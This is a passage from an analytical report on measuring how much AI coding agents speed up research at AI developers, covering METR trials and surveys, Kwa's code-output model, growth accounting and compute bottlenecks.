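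Some AI-assisted work wouldn't have been done without AI, and METR calls an extreme case of this a "Cadillac task". The 800 error fixes that would have taken an Anthropic engineer four years are probably an example. In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened otherwise. In a small sample from METR's transcript study, one person would have skipped work that made up about 47% of the estimated manual hours.

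In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) separates three measures and shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, they come in a fixed order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are the ones a person would do without AI, and new tasks are the ones they choose when AI is available. In METR's example, an engineer with an eight-hour day writes documents and pull requests. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer does best by spending four hours on each.

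| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in a day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests in a day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Value of the day's work | 1.79 | 4 |
| Hours to do the old tasks | 8 | 4.8 |
| Hours to do the new tasks | 24 | 8 |

For the same engineer using the same tool, the uplift is 8/4.8 = 1.67 on old tasks, 4/1.79 = 2.24 in value and 24/8 = 3 on new tasks.

The order follows from what the engineer could have chosen. With AI, the engineer could do the old tasks in 4.8 hours and use the rest of the day to do more in the same proportions, which would give 1.67 times the value. The engineer would choose a different mix only if it were at least as good, so the uplift in value is at least 1.67. Without AI, an engineer with three times as many hours could do exactly the new tasks. There might be a quicker way to produce the same value by hand, so the uplift in value is at most three. *Formal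 Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets this out for any number of tasks.

The argument assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks accordingly. The developers in the early-2025 trial didn't know this. People who overrate AI may give up valuable work for tasks that only feel faster with AI, which can make the uplift in value lower than either of the other two uplifts. People also spend time using a new tool to learn what it can do, and any benefit from that time comes later.

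Research methods count the additional work differently. Transcript studies and Epoch AI's estimates count it as the full time it would have taken by hand, so they measure something close to the uplift on new tasks. Line and commit counts include all of it, however minor. Release counts include less, because a minor tool or a tidier file seldom leads to a release. A trial with a fixed list of pre-AI tasks would exclude the additional work and give too low a figure, because it would leave out the benefit of switching to tasks where AI helps more. METR's trials fall somewhere in between, because the developers chose their tasks knowing that they might get to use AI.

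Sorting work into categories doesn't solve the problem. METR discusses a 2025 study by Tamkin and McCrory, who estimated that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They combined two figures, an 80% time saving in conversations with Claude and the share of paid work in the matching job tasks. But a category such as preparing memos contains many kinds of work, and people may have shifted towards the memos that Claude writes well. If they shifted far enough, a huge time saving on the tasks in those conversations could come with almost no gain in value.

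A survey can ask about value directly. In METR's survey, the gap between 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value is about what the theory predicts, though METR had expected a larger one. METR describes an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Those four hours alone produce a speed gain of 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times for the week, very close to Anthropic's poll result, even though the website may not be very important.

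### Comparing the methods

The table below gives the likely error in each result if an analyst used it as an estimate of researcher uplift.

| Method | What it measures | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Time on tasks chosen beforehand | 0.84× | Out of date, and possibly too low |
| METR trial, late 2025 | Time on tasks chosen beforehand | 1.04× and 1.22× | Too low, because keen users and suitable tasks are missing |
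| Demirer and colleagues, commits | Amount of coding activity | 2.8× | Too high |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | Public software shipped | 1.3× | Unclear, because releases vary in size and quality |
| Epoch AI, Codex | Manual hours needed for merged code | Days above 24 hours rose from 2% to 8% | Too high if read as time saved |
| METR transcripts | Time saved on tasks done with Claude Code | 1.5× to 13× | Too high |
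| METR survey, speed | Perceived time saved on current tasks | 3× | Too high |
| METR survey, value | Perceived gain in useful work | 1.4× to 2× | Probably too high |
| Anthropic survey, August 2025 | Perceived productivity gain | 1.5× | Probably too high |
| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | Perceived output compared with no AI | About 4× | Too high |

The results can't be combined into a single estimate because they cover different people and tools. METR's trials ended before Mythos Preview existed, and no participant was working on a frontier model at the time. Greenblatt's estimate and the answers about value in METR's survey are the spring 2026 findings closest to researcher uplift, and they all fall between 1.4 and 2. But they are all judgements, and most come from people with weaker tools than Anthropic's staff had.

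The strongest case for a higher number is based on code counts. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

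## From lines of code to research output

Anthropic reported that its engineers produced 8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI agents, and more than 45 times as much in the third. A model Kwa published in July converts the factor of 8 into a researcher uplift of about 2.8. That estimate hardly changes with the assumption that would normally matter most, but at a factor of 45 the estimate is sensitive to it.

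### What the two figures count

The code output factor is the code merged per engineer now, divided by the same figure from a period before AI agents. Merging means adding a change to the company's shared codebase.

Anthropic gives two baselines for the eightfold rise in output per engineer. The introduction to *When AI builds itself* compares today with 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The inconsistency probably makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. If the 2025 average was 1.5 times the 2024 level, the five-year average would be 10% above the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 8.8 times the 2024 level.

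The second figure comes from the amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). It compares the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer from July to September 2026 with the average for 2024. The baseline is clear, but the definition of output is looser. The quoted sentence refers to code "contributed" to the codebase and doesn't define "engineer". The denominator in the earlier chart was everyone who had written any code in the previous twelve months. Counting fewer people or more kinds of code would raise the factor without anyone working faster.

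The jump between the two figures is large enough to make a change of definition worth checking.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with before agents | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5× | – |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8× | 2.3× |
| Q2 2026 | 8× | 1.4× |
| Q3 2026 | More than 45× | At least 5.6× |

The first two rows come from Kwa. If output had kept growing at its average pace from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the factor for the third quarter would have been about 14. Anthropic's staff got stronger models during the summer, so the excess over 14 may be real.

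Claude's share of the code offers a rough check. If people still wrote as many lines themselves as in 2024, Claude's share would be 87.5% when total code is 8 times the 2024 level and 97.8% when it is 45 times. The published shares, "more than 80%" for May and "more than 90%" for September, are consistent with both. But if the September share was really 92%, the other 8% would be 3.6 times everything the engineers produced in 2024, and they are surely not typing more than they did then. Anthropic notes that its records miss some of Claude's lines and that the unattributed lines include automatically generated code, which can be very long and involve almost no research.

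### The basic calculation

Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard equation in economics for output that needs two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what colleagues considered reasonable. If AI doesn't help at all with the other work, that input stays at 1 and the uplift U depends only on the code output factor M:

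U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Each doubling of code raises research output by 41%, because the other half of the work hasn't changed. An eightfold increase in code is three doublings, so it multiplies research output by about 2.8 (1.41 × 1.41 × 1.41).

Kwa is quite uncertain about β and says that a fuller analysis should vary it, since the uplift depends heavily on it. The uplift is 1.87 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and 4.29 if they spent 70%. It falls below 2 whenever the old coding share was under a third. Any help with the other work would raise the estimate. For example, speeding up that work by 1.3 times would raise it from 2.83 to 3.22.

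### Why the elasticity hardly matters at 8

Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. If writing code takes 1% less time relative to other work, researchers produce about σ% more code relative to that work. When σ is 1, they keep spending half their time on coding however fast it becomes. When σ is below 1, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less of their time coding and more on whatever is holding them up. When σ is above 1, code can replace some of the other work, so researchers spend more of their time coding. For instance, a researcher might run ten experiments because that is easier than working out which one to run.

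Kwa's general version therefore needs a second quantity, g, which is how many times more code a researcher produces per hour of coding. The uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe g, but the code output factor reveals something about it. Total code rises because people write more per hour and because they change the number of hours they spend coding:

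M = g × (share of time on coding now) / (share of time on coding before)

If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, the share now is β × g^(σ − 1) divided by U^(σ − 1). Putting that into the previous line gives

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

For any chosen elasticity, there are now two equations and two unknowns, g and U. With σ = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, U = (g + 1)/2, so M = 8 requires g = 4.83 and gives an uplift of U = 2.91. Researchers would spend 83% of their time coding instead of 50%, which is consistent with M = 4.83 × 83/50 = 8.

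These are the main rows of Kwa's results for M = 8.

| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour, compared with before | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1.0 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2.0 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3.0 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The elasticity increases tenfold from top to bottom, but the uplift rises by only a fifth. Two effects nearly cancel. With a higher elasticity, a given speedup in coding is worth more, because researchers can shift more of their work into it. But a higher elasticity also means that they spent more hours coding, so the speedup needed to explain eight times as much code is smaller. Kwa works out the size of both effects for elasticities near 1:

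change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The first term in the square brackets is the extra value of a given speedup, and the second is the reduction in the speedup itself. They are equal when ln M = 2, or M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to this, so the bracket is 0.08. Multiplying by 0.25 gives 0.02, so raising the elasticity by one unit changes the uplift by only about 2%.

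The model also sets a lower bound on the elasticity. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions (σ = 0), even instantaneous coding would free up only the half of the week people used to spend on it. They would do twice as much other work and need twice as much code, so code output could not rise eightfold. Kwa considers any elasticity below 0.5 implausible, because people would have to write code more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17% of their time on it.

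That inference assumes that people write only as much code as their research needs. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software production. This isn't quite the same quantity, but if it is used in Kwa's equations, coding would have to speed up about 270-fold to explain the eightfold rise. Kwa would take this as evidence that the elasticity at Anthropic is higher, but someone who trusts the low estimate could just as reasonably conclude that Anthropic's staff are producing more code than their research can use.

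### The same formula at 45

The calculation in this section is this report's own, because Kwa wrote before the 45-fold figure came out. It uses Kwa's equations and assumes that coding takes half of working time and that other work gets no faster.

With an elasticity of 1, the uplift is the square root of 45, or 6.7. The natural logarithm of 45 is 3.81, so the bracket in the sensitivity formula is now 7.25 − 3.81 = 3.44. Multiplying by 0.25 gives a sensitivity of 0.86 per unit of elasticity, compared with 0.02 before. This approximation holds only near an elasticity of 1, so the table shows exact solutions.

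| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour, compared with before | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if M = 45 | Uplift if M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550× | 4% | 3.7× | 2.75× |
| 0.7 | 116× | 19% | 4.9× | 2.80× |
| 1.0 | 45× | 50% | 6.7× | 2.83× |
| 1.5 | 27× | 84% | 9.6× | 2.86× |
| 2.0 | 23× | 96% | 12.2× | 2.91× |

The new estimate more than triples across the same range of elasticities that moved the earlier one by 6%. The earlier estimate happened to be insensitive to elasticity because of the second-quarter figure, and anyone who quotes 6.7 as the uplift for the third quarter is assuming an elasticity of 1.

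The speedups in the second column also look too high. If coding started at half the week, coding time can at most double, so a 45-fold rise in lines of code means at least 22.5 times as much code per hour, whatever the elasticity. Kwa treated about 23 as the highest believable value. With that limit, only elasticities of about 2 or more would remain, and engineers would be coding almost all the time. Running agents in parallel may have made the limit obsolete. Or many of the new lines may not be comparable with those people wrote in 2024, in which case 45 is the wrong number to put into the formula.

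Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by reporting what share of their time its engineers now spend on coding, including directing agents. If it is about a fifth, the table suggests an uplift near 5, and if it is still half, 6.7. This statistic would determine the elasticity, but it wouldn't show whether the lines of code have any value.

### Are the new lines worth as much as the old ones?

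The method assumes that a line of code merged in 2026 is as valuable as one merged before 2025. This assumption looks fair for the second quarter in terms of correctness and readability. Opinion at Anthropic is divided, but many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. However, similar code quality does not show that each line is as valuable to research.

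AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. To account for this, Kwa built a second version of the model, in which the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold rise implies speedups of 22.6 times for low-stakes code and 2.8 times for high-stakes code. About three quarters of the lines are then low-stakes, and the uplift is 2.49. Varying the old low-stakes share of coding time from 30% to 90% gives uplifts between 2.33 and 2.66. Accounting for the two kinds of code therefore lowers the estimate, but it stays above 2.

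The uplift estimate could fall below 2 if AI makes code wordier. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa uses 1.83 as an uncertain central estimate. Dividing the 8-fold increase in lines by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, for which the mixed-code model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

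Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and that the Mythos models don't seem much wordier than the Opus models before them. Kwa concludes that most of the later rise to 8 times must come from something other than wordier code. The argument is reasonable, but its premises are uncertain. Claude's share of the code probably passed 50% only around the start of 2026, so a growing share of AI-written code could still have inflated the line count afterwards. Kwa also concedes that engineers who work very fast may stop reading the code and so fail to trim it.

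Anthropic could measure wordiness directly by having a model delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code, without changing what each program does, and comparing how much is left. Counting merged changes instead of lines would also help. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer, which would mean an uplift of only 1.29 under Kwa's basic formula. The 67% figure describes an earlier stage of adoption, so it doesn't contradict the eightfold rise, but a pull-request count for the third quarter of 2026 would show whether engineers are making many more changes or much longer ones.

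Some of the new code is extra work that takes little effort, such as Kwa's example of reworking all of a project's statistics for one check. The model already allows for diminishing returns, so Kwa would apply a further discount only if people write more of this code than the model predicts.

Kwa also offers a lower limit on the value of this code. If AI makes such a task 25 times faster, a sensible researcher would spend an hour on it only if the result were worth at least an hour of core coding by hand. The result would have taken 25 hours by hand, so each of those hours must be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, as much as an hour of core coding by hand. This is a very low floor, however. If three eighths of today's code is as valuable as the old code and the rest is worth a tenth as much, an eightfold rise in lines is only a 3.5-fold rise in value, for which the basic formula gives 1.87.

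The argument for a floor assumes that people choose their tasks sensibly. Kwa accepts that they may code more than they should because working with agents is fun or because company policy encourages it. Kwa attributes part of the developers' misjudgement in METR's early-2025 trial to inexperience with AI, which doesn't apply at Anthropic, but expects badly spent time to become a bigger problem as coding gets faster. It is therefore more of a concern for the 45-fold figure than for the eightfold one, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

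Code can also be valuable without contributing to research. Anthropic sells software, including Claude Code, and improving its products brings in customers without making the next model better. Kwa agrees that the uplift for research would be lower if the gains are concentrated in jobs outside research. A separate count for research teams would show whether they are.

### Whose code is in the average

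The number of contributors could distort the factor in either direction. If sales staff start writing small programs, they lower the average, so the gain for engineers would be larger than 8. If occasional contributors stop coding, the average rises even though nobody has become more productive. Kwa thinks the second effect is unlikely to be large.

The eightfold figure is a ratio of averages, so a few very heavy users could raise it well above the median engineer's increase. Suppose nine engineers out of ten produce 3 times as much code as before and the tenth, who runs a fleet of agents, produces 53 times as much. The average is 8. If the square-root formula applies to each person separately, the nine have an uplift of 1.73 and the tenth has 7.28, for an average of 2.29. Applying the formula to the average increase instead gives 2.83, and this overstatement grows as output becomes more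 unequal.

### The disagreement at METR

After weighing the objections, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents alone. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that its overall progress was well short of doubling, because progress also depends on computing power.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has risen only about 2.5 times. Rush is also more concerned than Kwa about who the average covers.

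Under Kwa's basic formula, a 2.5-fold increase in useful code gives an uplift of 1.58, close to the 1.55 that Redwood Research estimated by judgement in the spring. The two sides can therefore accept the same formula and still disagree about whether the uplift is above 2, because that requires useful code to have risen more than fourfold.

The third-quarter figure of 45 makes an uplift below 2 harder to defend. With an elasticity of 1, an uplift that low would require 45 to overstate the rise in useful code by a factor of more than 11. Rush's discount of roughly a factor of three would leave 15 times as much useful code and an uplift of 3.9. A much steeper discount is possible if the filing counts generated files or a narrower group of engineers, and Anthropic could rule that out by publishing the quarterly series under one definition.

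## Growth accounting: separating labor from compute

AI developers hired more people and bought more chips while their engineers adopted coding agents. Any of the three could have sped up research, but an estimate of researcher uplift covers only the coding agents. Economists use growth accounting for this kind of problem. It divides the growth of an output among its inputs and leaves an unexplained remainder.

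### Solow's residual

The economist Robert Solow set out the method in 1957. For an economy that makes its output from labor and capital (machines and buildings),

output growth = a × capital growth + (1 − a) × labor growth + residual

The weight a is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%. Nobody can observe this directly, so economists use capital's share of total costs. A firm that minimizes its costs shifts spending between machines and workers until the last dollar spent on either adds the same output. At that point, if doubling every input would double output, each input's weight equals its share of total costs.

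Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labor by 1%, and capital makes up 30% of costs and labor 70%. Capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth (0.3 × 4) and labor for 0.7 (0.7 × 1), which leaves a residual of 1.1.

When Solow applied the method to the United States from 1909 to 1949, growth in capital explained only about an eighth of the rise in output per hour of work. He attributed the rest, known as the residual, to technical change in a very broad sense. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large residual a year earlier, called it a "measure of our ignorance". That name is better because the residual includes not only inventions but also better-educated workers, machines that run for longer hours, faulty price data and errors in the weights given to the inputs. Economists can shrink it just by measuring an input more accurately.

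An analyst could easily make the mistake of accounting for an AI developer's staff and chips, then attributing all the remaining progress to AI tools. That remainder also includes the effects of better training data, ideas copied from competitors and every measurement error.

### Two accounts for an AI developer

An AI developer needs two accounts, one for capability and one for research. The first splits capability growth between larger training runs and better methods:

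capability growth = training compute growth + algorithmic efficiency growth

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If this year's methods need a third as much computing power as last year's, efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the capability growth that training compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate Solow's residual. The estimate therefore partly reflects unmeasured factors and measurement errors. This problem is worse for recent models, because public estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024.

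The second account explains the research that improves the algorithms:

research input growth = a × (headcount growth + uplift growth) + b × research compute growth

Growth rates here are natural logarithms of growth factors, so effects that multiply can be added. A doubling counts as 0.69, a tripling as 1.10 and a fourfold rise as 1.39. AI tools enter the accounting through uplift. Growth in algorithmic efficiency that the research inputs don't explain is a second residual.

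Multiplying headcount by uplift gives a rough figure for effective labor, but it treats adding a colleague as equivalent to making an existing one faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why this overstates what the new colleague adds. Doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same things twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce hardly more than one.

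Growth accounting can also count agents twice. They run on the company's own chips, so their work raises uplift while the compute they use is included in research compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An analyst who counts agents as labor should subtract the compute they use from the compute available for experiments.

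There is a deeper problem with the first account, which assumes that training compute and algorithms contribute separately. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others suggesting that algorithms for pretraining improved by about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some improvements evidently pay off only in large training runs. In the extreme case, with A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute,

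capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T both start at 1, doubling both multiplies capability by four, and the usual accounting attributes half of that growth to algorithms. But doubling A alone would have left capability unchanged, while doubling T alone would have doubled it. If real training is anything like this, AI tools could speed up research on algorithms without producing better models until the developer buys more chips.

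### Redwood's formula

Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt uses a simple version of the research account:

research speedup = uplift^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Greenblatt's formula expresses staff speed and computing power as multiples of their starting values. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both doubles the speed of research. The formula gives the speed at one moment, before ideas become harder to find, and Greenblatt offers it only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

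Holding research compute at 1 isolates the effect of AI tools. An uplift of 4 then makes research 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast, assuming, as Greenblatt does, that two thirds of progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs.

To double overall progress, research has to go 2.5 times as fast, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. That requires an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. The other exponents Greenblatt finds plausible change this answer a great deal.

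| Exponent on labor | Research speedup at an uplift of 4 | Overall speedup at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15× | 1.75× | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 3.7 |

With an exponent of 0.7, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would already have doubled overall progress. With an exponent of 0.3, staff would need to be five times more productive than that to double it.

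Kwa calculates from the same formula that an uplift of about 3.5 is enough to double research speed. On Greenblatt's assumptions, doubling research speed would make overall progress only 1.67 times as fast, and Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress.

The two-thirds share also matters. Among the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected, one has algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year for pretraining alone, and another has it growing tenfold a year for the whole training process. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Assuming 4.5-fold growth in compute, algorithms account for 42% of progress on the first estimate and 60% on the second. At 42%, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 9.

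### Taking the weights from budgets

Solow's approach would set the exponents to the shares of developers' spending that go to labor and compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does this for research in general and gets 0.7 for labor, because salaries make up around 70% of American research and development spending. That is probably much too high for AI research, which uses far more computing power than most research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put the weight on compute at about two thirds, leaving one third for labor. An uplift of 4 would then make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of nearly 16.

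Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. It spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI, which couldn't separate out staffing costs. Even if the other $5.6 billion had all gone to researchers, labor's share would have been 58%. That money also covered running Claude for customers, sales and all other expenses, so the true share must be well below 58%. Redwood's 0.55 is therefore close to the highest value consistent with these figures.

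Budget shares equal the true weights only if the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If Anthropic wants more chips than its suppliers can deliver, an extra chip is worth more to its research than it costs, and the budget understates compute's importance. A shortage of excellent researchers makes the budget understate labor's importance instead. Budgets still show what the company believes, since it wouldn't spend billions of dollars on chips if it expected spending that money on people to be more useful.

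### Whether compute is a hard limit

A fixed exponent implies that more labor always helps, even if the number of chips stays the same. Many people who study AI progress doubt this. Researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power by choosing and designing experiments more carefully and running them at a small scale. But they eventually have to test their ideas, and some that work in small models fail in large ones.

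The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses how far labor can stand in for compute. With equal weights, L for effective labor and C for research compute,

research input = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of labor can break through. The table holds research compute fixed.

| Elasticity | Research speed with 4× labor | With 40× labor | With unlimited labor |
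|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3× | 15× | No ceiling |
| 1 | 2.0× | 6.3× | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 1.9× | 4.5× | 32× |
| 0.7 | 1.8× | 3.3× | 5× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Epoch AI's researchers have pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing, though they say no good estimate exists for AI research. They consider 0.7 low enough for an acceleration driven only by software to fizzle out. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, quotes and disputes that argument. Davidson is more optimistic about substitution, and his worked example uses a ρ of −0.2, which is an elasticity of 0.83. Greenblatt's formula corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

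At today's uplifts, this disagreement has little effect on measurements unless the elasticity is very low. With four times as much labor, research goes between 1.8 and 2 times as fast for any elasticity from 0.7 to 1, a narrower range than Greenblatt's uncertainty about the exponent produces. With 40 times as much labor, the results differ by a factor of two, and the gap keeps growing as labor increases. The dispute over the compute bottleneck is therefore mainly about what happens when AI does most of the research.

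Assumptions about how labor and compute combine may help explain Anthropic's estimate that overall progress would double only at an uplift of about 40. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3, and as Greenblatt understands it, a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project gives about 8. Keeping Greenblatt's two-thirds share, an elasticity of 0.6 with equal weights gives almost exactly 40, as does an elasticity of 1 with a labor exponent of 0.25. Anthropic hasn't published its method, but its figure doesn't require unusual assumptions about research.

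### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Computing power became much cheaper over that decade, while salaries didn't. The more easily compute can replace people, the more companies should have increased their compute per employee in response. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared the logarithm of research compute per employee with the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute. The slope is the elasticity, which they estimated at 2.58. That would make compute and labor very good substitutes.

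Their second version measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Frontier models grew faster than the price of computation fell, so each such experiment became more expensive. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

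Both results depend on research compute, but Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. A wrong fraction does not distort the results as long as it is constant, because it shifts all the observations equally. But a constant fraction also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in the data, and the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond to the cost of those experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

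Whitfill and Wu's assumption that experiments use a third as much compute as training now looks doubtful. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, which is nine times as much for experiments as for training.

Their headcounts mix researchers with sales and operations staff, and they filled in many wages from job postings and salary websites. Cause and effect could also run both ways, since a company that decides to expand may push up the wages it pays. The first version has a further flaw that better data wouldn't fix. If it described research correctly, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the slope, but it changed the slope completely. The findings neither establish a hard limit nor rule one out, so Cunningham and colleagues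 reasonably call them inconclusive.

Modelers still simplify in opposite directions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only research input. Under that assumption, making engineers more productive would not speed up research at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on when AI can replace human thinking and leaves a full treatment of compute's roles to later research.

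A LessWrong post, *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, objects that formulas like the one above are static. They describe how a month's research depends on that month's people and chips, but the dispute is about what happens as improvements build on one another. For example, better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments next year. This works only if researchers can keep their experiments the same size. If experiments have to grow in step with frontier models, better algorithms increase the size of both by the same factor, and the number of experiments doesn't change.

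The most direct test would be to randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to teams inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues consider that expensive and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling both would double progress, the answers determine the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. At an elasticity of 1, the first two answers multiply to 2, such as 1.4 and 1.4. At 0.25, each would be about 1.2. Managers can misjudge these effects, but they choose between researchers and compute in every budget.

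### When ideas get harder to find

In Solow's accounts, this year's labor and capital produce this year's output. Research is different because it adds to a stock of methods that the company keeps. More research input makes the stock grow faster, but a larger stock can make the next improvement harder to find. The usual equation, from the economist Charles Jones, is

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

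where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research input and k is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. When growth is steady, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research input.

Cunningham and colleagues put that ratio at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The figures from Ho and Whitfill give just under 1. At a ratio of 1, a developer has to triple its research input every year to keep its algorithms improving at the same pace. In the simplest case, where λ and β both equal 1, a developer whose research input stayed constant might see its efficiency rise from 1 to 3 in one year, then to 5, then to 7. The annual gain would fall from a factor of 3 to 1.7 and then to 1.4.

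Diminishing returns also limit how much a new tool can speed up progress. Suppose research input is already tripling every year and a coding agent causes a one-time doubling of research speed. The rate of algorithmic progress doubles at first, then falls back because the developer uses up the easier ideas sooner. In the simplest case, the developer makes 1.46 years' worth of ordinary progress in the first year after the change, 1.11 in the second and 1.04 in the third. It ends up permanently about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been at the old rate.

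Greenblatt's speedups are first-day figures of this kind. To keep algorithmic progress at double its old rate, research input would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If AI tools supplied the difference, uplift would have to grow more than sevenfold every year. An evaluator should therefore track both the level of uplift and its growth rate, because a developer whose uplift has levelled off at 3 may be progressing no faster than it did before it had any AI tools.

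Uplift could rise because better models speed up the research behind their successors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI took over AI research, this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

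They compare this with the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's poll. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code, when the benefit of AI tools was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. That estimate is high because staff overestimate their gains and labor is only one input to research. Applying Redwood's exponent lowers it to about 5%. Both figures are averages over more than a year, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

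### How fast the other inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The world's computing capacity for AI grew 2.6 times over the latest year, so the leading developers are taking a growing share of it. They still have some room to do so, since OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But if a company's computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, its share increases by about half every year, which can't continue for long.

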